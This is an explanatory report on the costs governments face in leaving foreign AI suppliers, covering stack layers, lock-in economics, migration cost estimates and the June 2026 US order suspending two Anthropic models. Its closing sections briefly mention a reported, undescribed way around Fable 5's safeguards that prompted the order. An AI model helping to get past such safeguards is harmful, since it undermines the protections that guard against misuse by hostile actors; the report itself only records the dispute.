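# Switching costs and lock-in when governments depend on a foreign AI stack

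## What a foreign AI stack is and why leaving one is costly

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer citizens' questions, sort and translate documents, and support defence work, but few make the technology themselves. Each service needs an AI stack, which is made up of chips, cloud, a model and an application, along with the data and staff that go with them. When a foreign company controls an essential layer of the stack, the government is a dependent state, and the country whose law governs the company is its supplier state. The supplier state is usually the United States and sometimes China.

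Ministries have bought foreign software for decades, often sensibly. This becomes a problem when leaving a supplier costs more than putting up with a bad deal. Economists have studied that situation since the 1980s, mostly for bank customers, airline passengers and software users. Their work explains much about AI contracts but needs adjusting when the customer is a government.

### The layers, seen from a tax office

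Suppose a national tax office runs an assistant for taxpayers, and a self-employed plumber asks it whether she can deduct the cost of a van. The application, the program behind the chat window, looks up the office's guidance and the plumber's file. It combines these with her question and sends the text to a model, a very large set of numbers fixed during training, which produces an answer. The model runs on computers that the office rents from a cloud company, where specialised chips do the arithmetic. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. Training happens earlier, usually at the company that made the model.

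*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, names the companies that appear repeatedly at the lower layers of the stack. The table also covers the layers above.

| Layer | Its job in the tax assistant | Typical suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Do the arithmetic | Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cerebras for chips; HPE, Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo for servers |
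| Cloud | Rents out computing, storage and security tools | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Nebius |
| Model | Turns the question and the file into an answer | Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (United States); Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot (China); Mistral (France) |
| Application | Finds the right guidance, controls who sees what, shows the answer | Consultancies and software firms, or the office's own developers |
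| Data and staff | Supply the tax files and guidance; run and check the system | The office itself, often with contractors |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes similar layers and adds the talent, capital and governance that keep them going.

Abu Dhabi's government cloud, a $3.54 billion project in the CNAS index, follows much the same pattern as the table. It runs on Oracle's cloud and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. Deloitte handles the implementation, and the Emirati group G42 provides the underlying infrastructure. Three of those four suppliers are American.

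A government that takes over one layer of the stack still depends on foreign suppliers for the others. A tax office that moves its AI assistant from an American cloud to a national data centre will probably still run it on American chips, since Nvidia supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. CNAS concludes that national data centres shift the exposure from one layer of the American stack to another.

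### How concentrated supply is

The figure in widest circulation is that the United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. CNAS repeats it, and so do Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, a study of export controls on AI. It goes back to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI for May 2025, which put about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work.)

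Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, updated on 27 October 2026, gives a newer estimate, based on customs records, of where AI chips have ended up since 2022. It puts 72 per cent of the computing power in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, or 82 per cent together. This is lower than the earlier 90 per cent, but supply has not necessarily spread out, because the older estimate covered working clusters at one date and the newer one follows shipments over several years. Customs records may also undercount China, since Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total by the end of 2025. A fair summary is that the two countries together have between four-fifths and nine-tenths of the computing power, with more than seven-tenths in the United States alone.

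Woodward and Rogoyski write that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States and China, while CNAS, in its August 2026 update, writes "virtually all". The stronger claim holds on Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chat models by users' votes. American companies made 34 of its top fifty and Chinese companies the other 16. The first model from anywhere else, by Mistral, ranked 92nd. In the snapshot dated 22 November (Arena, 2026), Google, Meta and Anthropic held all of the first fifteen places. Votes on everyday chat are a rough guide to how a model would handle tax law, but no other country comes close enough for that to change the conclusion.

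For a dependent state, the licences of the models on the same leaderboard matter more than their nationalities. All 34 American models in the top fifty were proprietary, so users can reach them only through a company's service. Eleven of the 16 Chinese models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them on their own machines. A government can therefore find a strong model that no supplier can switch off remotely, though it will probably be Chinese.

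The lower layers offer less choice. By Epoch AI's count, five American hyperscalers, the very large technology companies that run most of the world's data centres, held 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

### Switching cost, lock-in and the outside option

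A switching cost is everything a user must spend or lose to move from one supplier to another. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces it to any investment specific to the current seller that the buyer must make again for a new one. For the tax office, this means a new procurement, a rewritten application and a fresh round of testing. Some of the investment is easy to overlook. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) lists what ties an organisation to an AI vendor after adoption: workflows built around the model, pipelines for fine-tuning it (extra training on the user's own examples), libraries of tested instructions, and tools connected to its output.

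A user is locked in when switching would cost more than it would gain. If a rival would save a tax office 2 million a year over a five-year contract, the gain is 10 million. The office is locked in if switching costs 14 million, but it should move if switching costs 8 million. Lock-in is therefore a matter of degree, and it can end when the supplier raises its price or a much better model comes out.

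A government's outside option is its best alternative if it loses or refuses its current supplier. For the tax office, that might be another American model, an open-weight model on its own servers, or a telephone line with more clerks. Even a good outside option may be expensive to switch to. The worse the option, the weaker the government's bargaining position.

### Cheap first, expensive later

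A contract usually fixes today's price but leaves later prices open. Once the buyer has settled in, the supplier can charge more than a new supplier would, by up to the cost of switching. Suppliers know this before the first contract, so they compete for the buyer with low opening prices. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) call this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" in *Coordination and Lock-In*, the standard survey of research on switching costs.

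The simplest version covers two years. Suppose serving the tax office costs any supplier 10 million a year, and switching suppliers would cost the office 4 million. In the second year, the chosen supplier can charge just under 14 million, because a rival charging 10 million would cost the office 14 million including the move. All the bidders expect this extra 4 million, so competition drives their first-year offers down to 6 million. The office pays 20 million over the two years, the same as it would have paid with no switching cost.

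Klemperer and Farrell both think lock-in is usually harmful. Suppliers with established customers tend to focus on keeping them rather than competing for each other's, which weakens competition for everyone. Buyers who expect to stay for years give less weight to today's price, so a price cut wins fewer of them. Low initial prices followed by high later ones also distort use. In Klemperer's example, people buy a better printer than they need because it is cheap, then print too little because the ink is expensive. A tax office could likewise buy a more capable AI assistant than it needs because installation is nearly free, then use it too little because each question is expensive. The government that signs the contract and gets the discount may also be out of office when the contract is renewed at a higher price.

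It is less clear how much locked-in buyers overpay in total. Klemperer conceded that there was little convincing field evidence, only a few laboratory experiments in which switching costs raised profits. Cabral (2008), in *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices*, argued that two-period models mislead because they have an artificial beginning and end. In his model, two sellers compete for the same buyer indefinitely. The current supplier raises its price and the challenger cuts its own to win the buyer, and when switching costs are small these changes roughly cancel out. Switching costs also make winning the buyer more valuable to both sellers, so both lower their prices a little and the average price falls. Large switching costs raise the average price, unless the sellers value future profits almost as much as present ones.

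A tax office with years of records and connected systems probably has large switching costs. Cabral's result also requires a challenger who bids seriously in every round, which a government with one plausible alternative does not have. The prediction that prices will start low and then rise is therefore more certain than any prediction about the total price, and a buyer does best to compare bids over the whole period of use. AI companies have an extra reason to attract customers with low prices now and recover the money later because, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, their borrowing far exceeds their earnings.

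Lock-in can also hurt customers without raising their bills. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a vendor decides how much effort to put into preventing harm, and the customer decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the customer can act on what it finds, by claiming compensation or credibly threatening to leave. High switching costs weaken that threat, so the customer monitors less and the vendor takes less care. In their worked example, which uses illustrative numbers, cutting the switching-cost index from 9 to 1 lowers the expected harm from 0.37 to 0.27. This can happen without bad faith from the vendor, though no one has yet measured the effect in real contracts.

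### Other people's choices

The tax office example has so far left out other users' choices. A product's installed base, meaning the users, systems and skills already committed to it, affects people who have not yet chosen. A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. The effect can be direct, as with telephones, or indirect, as when a popular computer attracts more software and so becomes more useful to all its owners.

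AI stacks create lock-in mainly through indirect network effects. If most ministries use one cloud, local software firms write for that cloud, universities teach its tools and contractors hire people who know it. A tax office that wants to leave must then hire from a smaller pool of engineers and do without some ready-made products, even if its own system is simple. Farrell and Klemperer call these burdens "collective switching costs". Early choices constrain later buyers, so the first ministries to sign influence the outcome more than those that follow. A new supplier with a better product may fail to win customers because each buyer expects the others to stay.

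Economists disagree about how often lock-in leaves people with worse technology. Their usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Paul David described as an inferior layout that survived because it was adopted early. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the facts and doubted that network effects matter much in general. Klemperer considers their doubt about network effects a minority view.

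National AI models offer a small test of lock-in. CNAS finds that 14 of the 25 government-backed projects that disclose their base model used Meta's open-weight Llama family, yet the best-placed model under a Llama licence ranked only 263rd on Arena's list. Habit and accumulated tooling may partly explain Llama's wide use, as may the fact that many projects began when Llama was stronger. The choice of base model is also changing. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), Chinese models were largely absent from such projects before 2025 and now appear in six countries.

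### What changes when the customer is a state

A state that depends on a foreign AI supplier risks losing the service altogether, because the supplier answers to another government, which may have no interest in the sale. In the textbook case of lock-in, the worst outcome is a high price, since the seller profits from keeping the customer. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Foreign users regained access to the more widely used one on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes withdrawal commercially unattractive, but in June the government's order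 prevailed.

The supplier state may also want something other than money. Woodward and Rogoyski list limits on technology cooperation with China, security commitments and aligned procurement as conditions a government might have to accept for continued access. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for a partnership that includes a five-gigawatt AI campus. In the two-period argument, a low opening price can compensate a buyer for high prices later because the same company sets both. That reasoning fails when Washington or Beijing makes the later demands, because the buyer received no earlier discount in return for them.

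However, a state can pass laws that require every supplier to hand over data in a usable format or open its interfaces to competitors, whereas a bank customer has to accept the bank's terms. Farrell and Klemperer favour policy that leans towards compatibility, and Klemperer notes that government purchasing has unusual influence in markets with network effects, because one large buyer can shift what everyone else expects. Laws can also address harms that a locked-in customer would miss. Burnat and Davidson find that strong enough independent audit rights make a vendor take proper care however high the switching cost is.

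A dependent state's law governs what a supplier does on its territory and in its contracts, but it cannot cancel an order from the supplier's home state. If a small country asks for too much, the supplier may also choose to leave its market.

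## Estimating what it would cost to leave

A ministry can estimate its switching cost at any time, but the estimate is most useful before it signs a contract. The ministry lists the services that use the stack, traces each one through the stack's layers, identifies the parts that work with only one supplier, and prices their replacement. The first three steps need as much care as the pricing, because contracts and invoices rarely show everything a service depends on.

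### Finding what depends on the supplier

The list should start from what citizens and officials use, such as a taxpayer assistant, a fraud check or a translation tool. Starting from suppliers' bills is quicker but can mislead, as UK public sector figures illustrate. *This rise of the splinternet*, published by the trade magazine Computer Weekly in 2026, used data from the procurement tracker Tussell on spending by more than 1,100 public bodies in the financial year 2023/24. It found that 95 per cent of them spent money on a hyperscaler's cloud, or 99 per cent when software that runs on those clouds was included. It put the bill for the clouds alone at £9.9 billion, more than half of what the public sector paid its 150 largest technology suppliers. The Ministry of Defence spent the most, at £1.09 billion, followed by the tax authority at £1.01 billion.

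The percentages are more reliable than the amounts in pounds. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the only hyperscaler that appears in the data under its own name. The rest of the spending goes through about 30 resellers, such as Capgemini and Softcat, and many of them also sell consultancy. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Summary of final decision* (2025) puts cloud spending by all British customers, public and private, at £10.5 billion in 2024, after growth of nearly 30 per cent a year. If the public sector had spent £9.9 billion the year before, it would have left little or nothing for private companies. A government blog post, *Improving public sector spending with the cloud cost data solution* (2025), repeats an official figure of more than £1 billion a year for the whole public sector, which is about what Computer Weekly's method gives for the Ministry of Defence alone. Because resellers'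 totals may include consultancy, a ministry that buys through one should ask for a bill that separates cloud services from advice.

Tracing a service means following one request from the user down to the chip and noting who controls each component it relies on. When a plumber logs in to ask about her van, one company's system may check her identity and another's may hold her file. Her question may then go to a third company's model, running on a fourth company's chips. A service can look domestic to its users and still stop working if one of these companies withdraws.

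Outsiders can do part of this tracing. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* examined public internet records, such as those showing which company receives an organisation's email, for 19 government departments and 10 local councils. It counted 2,823 connections, of which 1,894 led to the government's own or local infrastructure, 466 to Microsoft, 264 to Google and 137 to AWS. About two-thirds were therefore in-house, but a raw count gives a minor website the same weight as the system that logs everyone in. Microsoft's connections were concentrated in routing and staff identity, and Google's in verifying domains and users, so losing either could cut off services that run on the government's own machines. All but one of the 29 organisations relied on a supplier subject to US law. Public records show only a system's external connections, so a ministry needs its own engineers to trace the databases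 and models behind them.

The ministry then checks whether each component would work unchanged at another supplier. A file in a common format would, but a program that calls a database service sold by only one cloud would not, so the program belongs in the estimate. Such components accumulate easily because each one saves somebody work when they adopt it. In 2020 the consultancy Bain found that the average company used more than 50 services native to its main cloud provider. The figure is six years old and covers companies, not governments, but it gives an idea of how long the list can be. *Who Can Change Course* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, lists what an essential service may have to replace when it leaves a cloud, including application code, identity and monitoring services, fine-tuned models and staff skills.

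### Pricing the move

The hypothetical ministry in the table runs 25 services on one foreign supplier's cloud and models. It pays 40 million a year, and a rival would charge the same. Leaving would cost it 60 million.

| Component | How the ministry prices it | Cost, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Data transfer | Fee for moving all stored data once, at 5 per cent of a year's bill | 2 |
| Rewritten code | 20,000 days of work at 600 a day | 12 |
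| Rebuilt integrations | 15,000 days of work on logins, monitoring and links to other agencies | 9 |
| Retraining | 400 technical staff, at 20,000 each for courses and slower work | 8 |
| Security approval | Tests and fresh approval for 25 services, at 200,000 each | 5 |
| Parallel running | Six months of paying both suppliers | 20 |
| Contract penalties | Spending promised to the old supplier and no longer needed | 2 |
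| Lost capability | 50,000 more enquiries a year for human staff, at 8 each, for five years | 2 |
| Total | | 60 |

Data transfer is the component with the best evidence. Cloud companies have traditionally charged customers egress fees for moving data out. The CMA wanted to know how much these fees discourage switching, but it could not rely on what customers had paid, because customers put off by the fees never pay them. Its *Appendix M* instead multiplies the list price by the volume of data that each UK customer of AWS, Microsoft and Google stored. Moving everything once would cost the average customer between almost nothing and 10 per cent of a year's cloud spending. The published figures are ranges because the exact ones are confidential. Small customers would pay proportionately more. The method ignores discounts, so the estimate is too high for some large customers, and it assumes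 that data moves only once, so the estimate is too low for anyone who runs two systems side by side.

These fees have since come down. Microsoft says it has abolished them for customers who move their data to another provider. AWS waives them too, but when the CMA described its scheme, customers had to remove everything within 60 days, so a ministry that needs six months might not qualify. According to the CMA's *Appendix N*, IBM told the regulator that it would charge customers in the European Union only its own cost until January 2027 and nothing after that, in line with EU law, but that British customers would not get this rate. Even at the full list price, the fee is a thirtieth of the invented ministry's total, so abolishing it would barely change the decision to leave. The fee matters more to a government that wants to use two clouds permanently and must keep copying data between them.

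The largest cost of leaving is running the old and new systems in parallel. A tax office, for example, cannot shut down its old system until it knows the new one works, so it pays for both for some months. This cost depends almost entirely on how long the move takes, which is what planners know least about.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft sometimes charges AWS and Google more for its software than it charges some of its own cloud customers, and that the two rivals pass on at least part of the difference. A ministry that depends on Windows Server or Microsoft's database could therefore pay more every year to run the same workload on another cloud, and the estimate should include that extra cost.

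### Which layers are hardest to move

Better measurements exist for clouds than for models, so comparing the layers takes some reasoning as well as data.

The easiest part to replace is a model that an application reaches through a standard interface, meaning an agreed format for sending questions and receiving answers. Many companies accept the same format, as do the common programs for running open-weight models, so the technical change can be as small as a new address and password. Most of the remaining work is checking the new model's answers. A tax office could keep 1,000 real questions with answers approved by its lawyers, put them to both models and compare the mistakes. It will probably have to reword some instructions, because wording that suits one model may suit another less well. If it had fine-tuned a proprietary model, it must repeat the training with its own examples, because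 the supplier keeps the tuned model.

Agents are harder to move. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a case file. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to process a change of address, and the current model gets each step right 99 times in 100. If mistakes are independent and nothing catches them, the agent completes 82 per cent of cases without an error. A replacement that gets each step right 97 times in 100 completes only 54 per cent. The two models would look almost equally good on single questions, so the ministry has to test whole tasks. It may also have to rebuild the checks and permissions that its staff designed around the old model's behaviour.

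This part of the cost will probably grow as organisations hand more work to agents. Chief executives IBM surveyed in early 2026 said AI made 25 per cent of their operational decisions, and expected the share to reach 48 per cent by 2030. IBM's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, based on a survey of 1,000 executives, concludes that most leaders cannot yet move data, swap models and shift workloads when their circumstances change. IBM sells products for this purpose, so it has an interest in the finding.

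Cloud databases and identity systems are harder still to replace. Copying a database's contents is usually simple, but the programs around it contain commands that work only on one supplier's version. An identity system records who each employee is and what each may open. Every application consults it, so replacing it means changing all of them, often at about the same time. The research firm Jigsaw interviewed cloud customers for the CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation Qualitative Customer Research Final Report*. According to Tech Monitor, differences in interfaces, login methods and development platforms often put these customers off using several clouds. GIXtools' *Regulators sound out users on cloud services competition concerns* adds that customers found non-transferable code for databases and development platforms a bigger obstacle than restrictive software licences. Such interviews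 show why customers stay, but not how common each reason is.

The CMA is still working with Amazon and Microsoft on changes to this layer, while keeping the option of formal measures (*Actions on cloud and business software*). By October 2026 the two companies had taken steps to deliver the changes they announced in March, and the CMA concluded that more could be done. On 19 November it asked cloud developers for evidence about identity and access management, and about Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many machines (*Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

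The cost of leaving Nvidia's chips depends on what a government does with them, and is highest for one that trains its own models. Code written directly in CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, does not run on chips from AMD or Huawei until someone translates and retunes it. Code written in a general framework such as PyTorch moves more easily, though it may run slowly at first. A ministry that rents a finished model would leave this work to the supplier. One that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can choose serving software that supports several kinds of chip.

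Nvidia also offers "AI factories", ready-made computing centres that combine chips, networking and software frameworks. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) counts 25 countries where Nvidia has led or supported one, and reports that the company also offers its own tools for building models and trains local staff to use its products. Each of these makes it easier to start but adds something the country would have to replace if it changed chips.

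AI is making some of this work cheaper. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes agents that plan, write, test and revise software over many steps, which is much of the work of moving code between suppliers. People still have to specify what the system must do and confirm that it does it. If agents halved the invented ministry's bill for code and integrations, the total would fall by 10.5 million to 49.5 million. The ministry would still have to approve the new system, train its staff and pay two suppliers during the move.

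### When models are easy to swap

Some uses of AI create little lock-in, and changing models for them can take an afternoon. Drafting letters, translating documents, summarising reports and answering questions from published guidance are short tasks whose results a person can check. For these tasks, the cost of changing is small if the ministry uses a standard interface, keeps its own test questions and has not fine-tuned a proprietary model. A ministry that stays with its supplier pays part of this cost anyway, because suppliers regularly retire old models and the ministry has to retest its services each time a new version replaces the old one.

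The objection is weaker where an agent acts on official records or where an output affects someone's legal rights. A model that helps assess benefit claims may need new tests for errors and discrimination, and an official must approve it again. A classified defence network can use only models that the security authorities have already cleared.

Changing the model also leaves the layers below it unchanged. Many ministries choose from their cloud provider's catalogue, so they can replace one company's model with another's and still depend on the same cloud. Open-weight models and cheaper inference do not remove that dependence, as Marciniak notes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The CMA found in 2025 that AI had only a limited effect on customers' choice of cloud, but expected that effect to grow. Some customers in the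 Jigsaw interviews feared that AI would make it harder to change providers.

The nationality of the replacement also matters for a dependent state. A ministry that can switch between two American models in a day is well protected against a price rise by either company, but much less protected against a US government order that covers both.

### How often customers leave

If switching providers cost little, customers would probably do it fairly often. In its 2025 decision, the CMA reported that fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers switch in a year. It blamed egress fees, incompatible features and interfaces, and staff skills that do not transfer, and noted that many customers thought the costs of moving outweighed the benefits.

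The CMA's *Appendix H* reports how often customers switched between AWS, Microsoft and Google. The three companies gave the CMA lists of customers who spent more than $1,000 a year. The CMA counted a customer as having switched if its spending with one company fell by at least 85 per cent in a year and its spending with the others rose by at least 60 per cent of the amount it had cut. In 2022, 41 of 47,031 customers (about 0.09 per cent) met this test, and the figures for the previous two years were similar. Switched revenue never exceeded 0.13 per cent of the total, and few of the customers who switched were large.

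These numbers are somewhat too low because the data leave out smaller providers and the one-year window misses large organisations that move in stages, as most ministries would. AWS submitted a report by its economists arguing that customers can and do switch when they want to. A low rate could also mean that customers are satisfied rather than locked in. A ministry cannot work out its switching cost from the rate alone, but the rate does suggest that few organisations of its size have recently moved completely between the main clouds, so it will have few examples to copy.

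Surveys of whether customers intend to leave can help distinguish those who are content from those who are locked in, though the available surveys come from companies that compete with the hyperscalers. *The sovereignty tax* (Heaton, 2026) discusses research by Civo, a British cloud company, in which two-thirds of UK businesses said they might drop their American provider over concerns about control. Only 15 per cent had moved to a domestic provider, and one in four believed they could leave an American provider entirely. The two-thirds figure probably overstates demand, since respondents commit to nothing by saying they might leave. Even so, contentment alone does not easily explain the gap between that figure and the 15 per cent who had moved.

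The hosting company Leaseweb published a newer survey of businesses in the Netherlands, the UK, the United States and Germany in November 2026. *Nine-in-ten businesses can't ditch their cloud provider* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that only 11 per cent could move their critical work away from their largest provider within three weeks. Three weeks is a very short time for a planned move, so this figure does not show that the other businesses cannot leave, as the headline suggests. More usefully, 55 per cent said a move would take longer than three months or was not currently possible. The share that expected to need more than three months was lowest in Germany, at 40 per cent, and highest in the Netherlands, at 65 per cent. Dutch businesses estimated 4.7 months on average.

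These are guesses by managers, most of whom have presumably never attempted such a move. The CMA's *Appendix C*, on survey methods, treats switching as a concept that respondents need explained, and two respondents may have different moves in mind. The results are still a reasonable check on the invented ministry's six months of parallel running. That period looks realistic for a business but perhaps optimistic for a government with 25 services to approve.

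### How much more the supplier could charge

The invented ministry would pay 60 million once to leave its supplier, which is 12 million a year spread over five years. The supplier can therefore charge up to 12 million a year more than the rival, or 30 per cent on top of the rival's 40 million, before leaving pays for itself. If the supplier charged 11 million a year more, the ministry would save 55 million over five years by leaving but spend 60 million to do it, so it would stay.

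Interest raises the limit, because the ministry pays for the move now and receives the savings later. At 4 per cent a year, with savings arriving at the end of each year, five annual savings of 1 million are worth about 4.45 million today. Dividing 60 million by 4.45 gives a limit of about 13.5 million a year, or 34 per cent. The limit depends even more on how far ahead the ministry looks. Without interest, it is 20 million a year over three years and 6 million a year over ten.

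This is an upper limit, because the supplier may not know the ministry's costs or may charge less to win other contracts. The CMA found that Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, which suggests that customers pay for being locked in, but it did not measure how much. As an illustration, it calculated that prices 5 per cent above the competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year.

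Customers of VMware, whose software lets one computer do the work of several, have faced higher prices since Broadcom bought the company in November 2023. aggregoctt's *Most VMware users still "actively reducing their VMware footprint," survey finds* describes a January 2026 survey of 302 senior technology managers at large North American companies by the software company CloudBolt. Most were cutting back their use of VMware, yet CloudBolt called its report "The Mass Exodus That Never Was". CloudBolt sells tools to these customers, but it is plausible that when the price goes up, customers first move what is cheap to move and keep paying for the rest.

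An error in the estimate passes straight into the limit. The table gives some examples for the ministry, over five years and without interest.

| Change to the estimate | Cost of leaving, millions | Limit per year, millions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 12.0 |
| Ministry forgets retraining | 52 | 10.4 |
| Ministry counts 10 million of rebuilding that was due anyway | 60, should be 50 | 12.0, should be 10.0 |
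| Parallel running lasts 12 months | 80 | 16.0 |
| Rival pays 15 million towards the move | 45 | 9.0 |

Retraining is easy to overlook because its cost is not invoiced. It takes the form of slower work, unfilled posts and mistakes made on an unfamiliar system, and often falls on another department's budget. A ministry that omits it will conclude that it should leave once the supplier charges 10.4 million a year more than the rival. If it leaves when the difference is 11 million, it expects to gain 3 million but loses 5 million. Worse, it may run out of money or skilled people halfway through the move, with both systems running and neither complete.

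Overestimating the cost of leaving keeps a ministry on its current system. Some ministries count money they have already spent on that system, which they can't recover whether they stay or leave. Others include work they would have had to do anyway, such as replacing a 15-year-old case system. A ministry that makes either mistake will accept price rises it should refuse.

Rival cloud companies often give new customers credits, and large credits can considerably lower the cost of moving. Because prices may rise later, a comparison of staying and leaving should use the rival's likely price in the fourth and fifth years, or a price fixed in the contract.

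The single total can also hide services that would be cheap to move. If the ministry's translation tool costs 1 million a year and would cost 500,000 to move, the limit for that tool is 100,000 a year, or 10 per cent, compared with an average of 30 per cent across all 25 services. Separate estimates show which services the ministry could move first, provided that it counts shared items, such as the identity system, only once.

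Moving one of these small services is also the best test of the estimate. If moving the translation tool costs 900,000 instead of the estimated 500,000, the ministry should find out where the extra money went before it relies on the other 24 figures. It can also check the estimate against published accounts of completed migrations.

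## Judging how access could be withdrawn

The 60 million estimate is for a ministry that chooses when to leave. If its supplier or a foreign government ends the service first, the ministry faces many of the same costs with less time to prepare, and its users have no service until a replacement works. How much harm this does depends largely on whether the supplier or the foreign government makes the decision.

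| Route | Who decides | Notice | Scope | Duration | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the supplier | Supplier state | Hours or none | Whole models or products, possibly for every foreign user | Until the state relents; 18 days in June 2026 | Diplomacy, or a lawsuit in the supplier state's courts |
| Sanctions on the user | Supplier state, with the supplier choosing how to comply | Little or none | One person or body, and sometimes those who deal with it | Often years | A request to end the sanctions, or a licence for the supplier |
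| Enforcement of the supplier's terms | Supplier | Days to weeks, often after press reports | The services that break the terms | Until the customer changes its use, or for good | Whatever the contract provides |
| Pause of a shared service | Allied state that pays for it | None | Everything that comes through that state's contract | About a week in March 2025 | Political talks, or buying the same service directly |
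| Commercial withdrawal | Supplier | Usually months | A product, a region or a project | Usually for good | Notice periods, return of data and damages under the contract |

Commercial withdrawal is probably the most common route and the easiest to plan for. Suppliers retire old models on published dates and drop projects that no longer pay, as OpenAI did when it shelved a data-centre project in the UK. A government can write a notice period into its contract, but that helps much less when the supplier's own government orders the withdrawal.

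### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday.

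*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence to supply either model to any other country or any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under US export rules, a foreign person can be someone living in the United States who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own engineers.

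Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working, and most customers could go back to one of them. But businesses and government users in allied countries lost the two newest models without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, without any remedy under their contracts.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the customers most exposed were those whose software moved to the newest model automatically. If the tax office had set its assistant to use whichever Anthropic model was newest and strongest, the assistant could have moved to Fable 5 on 9 June and failed three days later. Naming Opus 4.8 in the settings would have kept the service running for taxpayers.

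Talks between Anthropic and the department led to a partial easing on 26 June. Commerce ended the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in return, the company added a safeguard against the reported bypass, promised the US government earlier access to future models for testing, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Foreign customers had lost the same service but had no part in these talks.

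### What the 26 June letter allowed

Accounts of the partial easing differ. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates the return of Mythos 5 to 30 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), which broke the story, reported on 26 June that the government had lifted its block on the model. The wording of Lutnick's second letter, which Semafor and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) both quote, resolves most of the discrepancy.

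The letter, dated 26 June, removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only and changed nothing for Fable 5. It covered the "entities identified in Annex A", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The requirement stayed for everyone else, and Lutnick kept the right to alter the list "at any time". Semafor reported that the list had more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, and Anthropic described them as US organisations. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in June.

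On a strict reading, Anthropic had never needed a licence to serve American citizens at these institutions. The permission it gained let it serve an institution's whole staff without checking citizenship, which made it practical to switch the model back on. Neither the published wording nor Anthropic's account suggests that any foreign government regained access that day. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5 for domestic and international partners. A foreign cyber-defence agency could therefore have to wait much longer than the 18 days the order was in force.

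### Whether the order was needed and lawful

The government acted after learning of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. In the first letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the problem and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

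Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said that other public models, which the government had not acted against, could produce the same results. It later tested several of them and reported that they could. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company within two days. Critics replied that Anthropic itself had advertised the underlying model as too dangerous for general release. Some observers suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

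Outsiders cannot judge how serious the bypass was because the government never published its evidence. Anthropic's tests weaken the case for singling out one company, but Anthropic had the most to gain from that result. A new safeguard and some promises satisfied the department within three weeks, which suggests that a smaller measure might have been enough.

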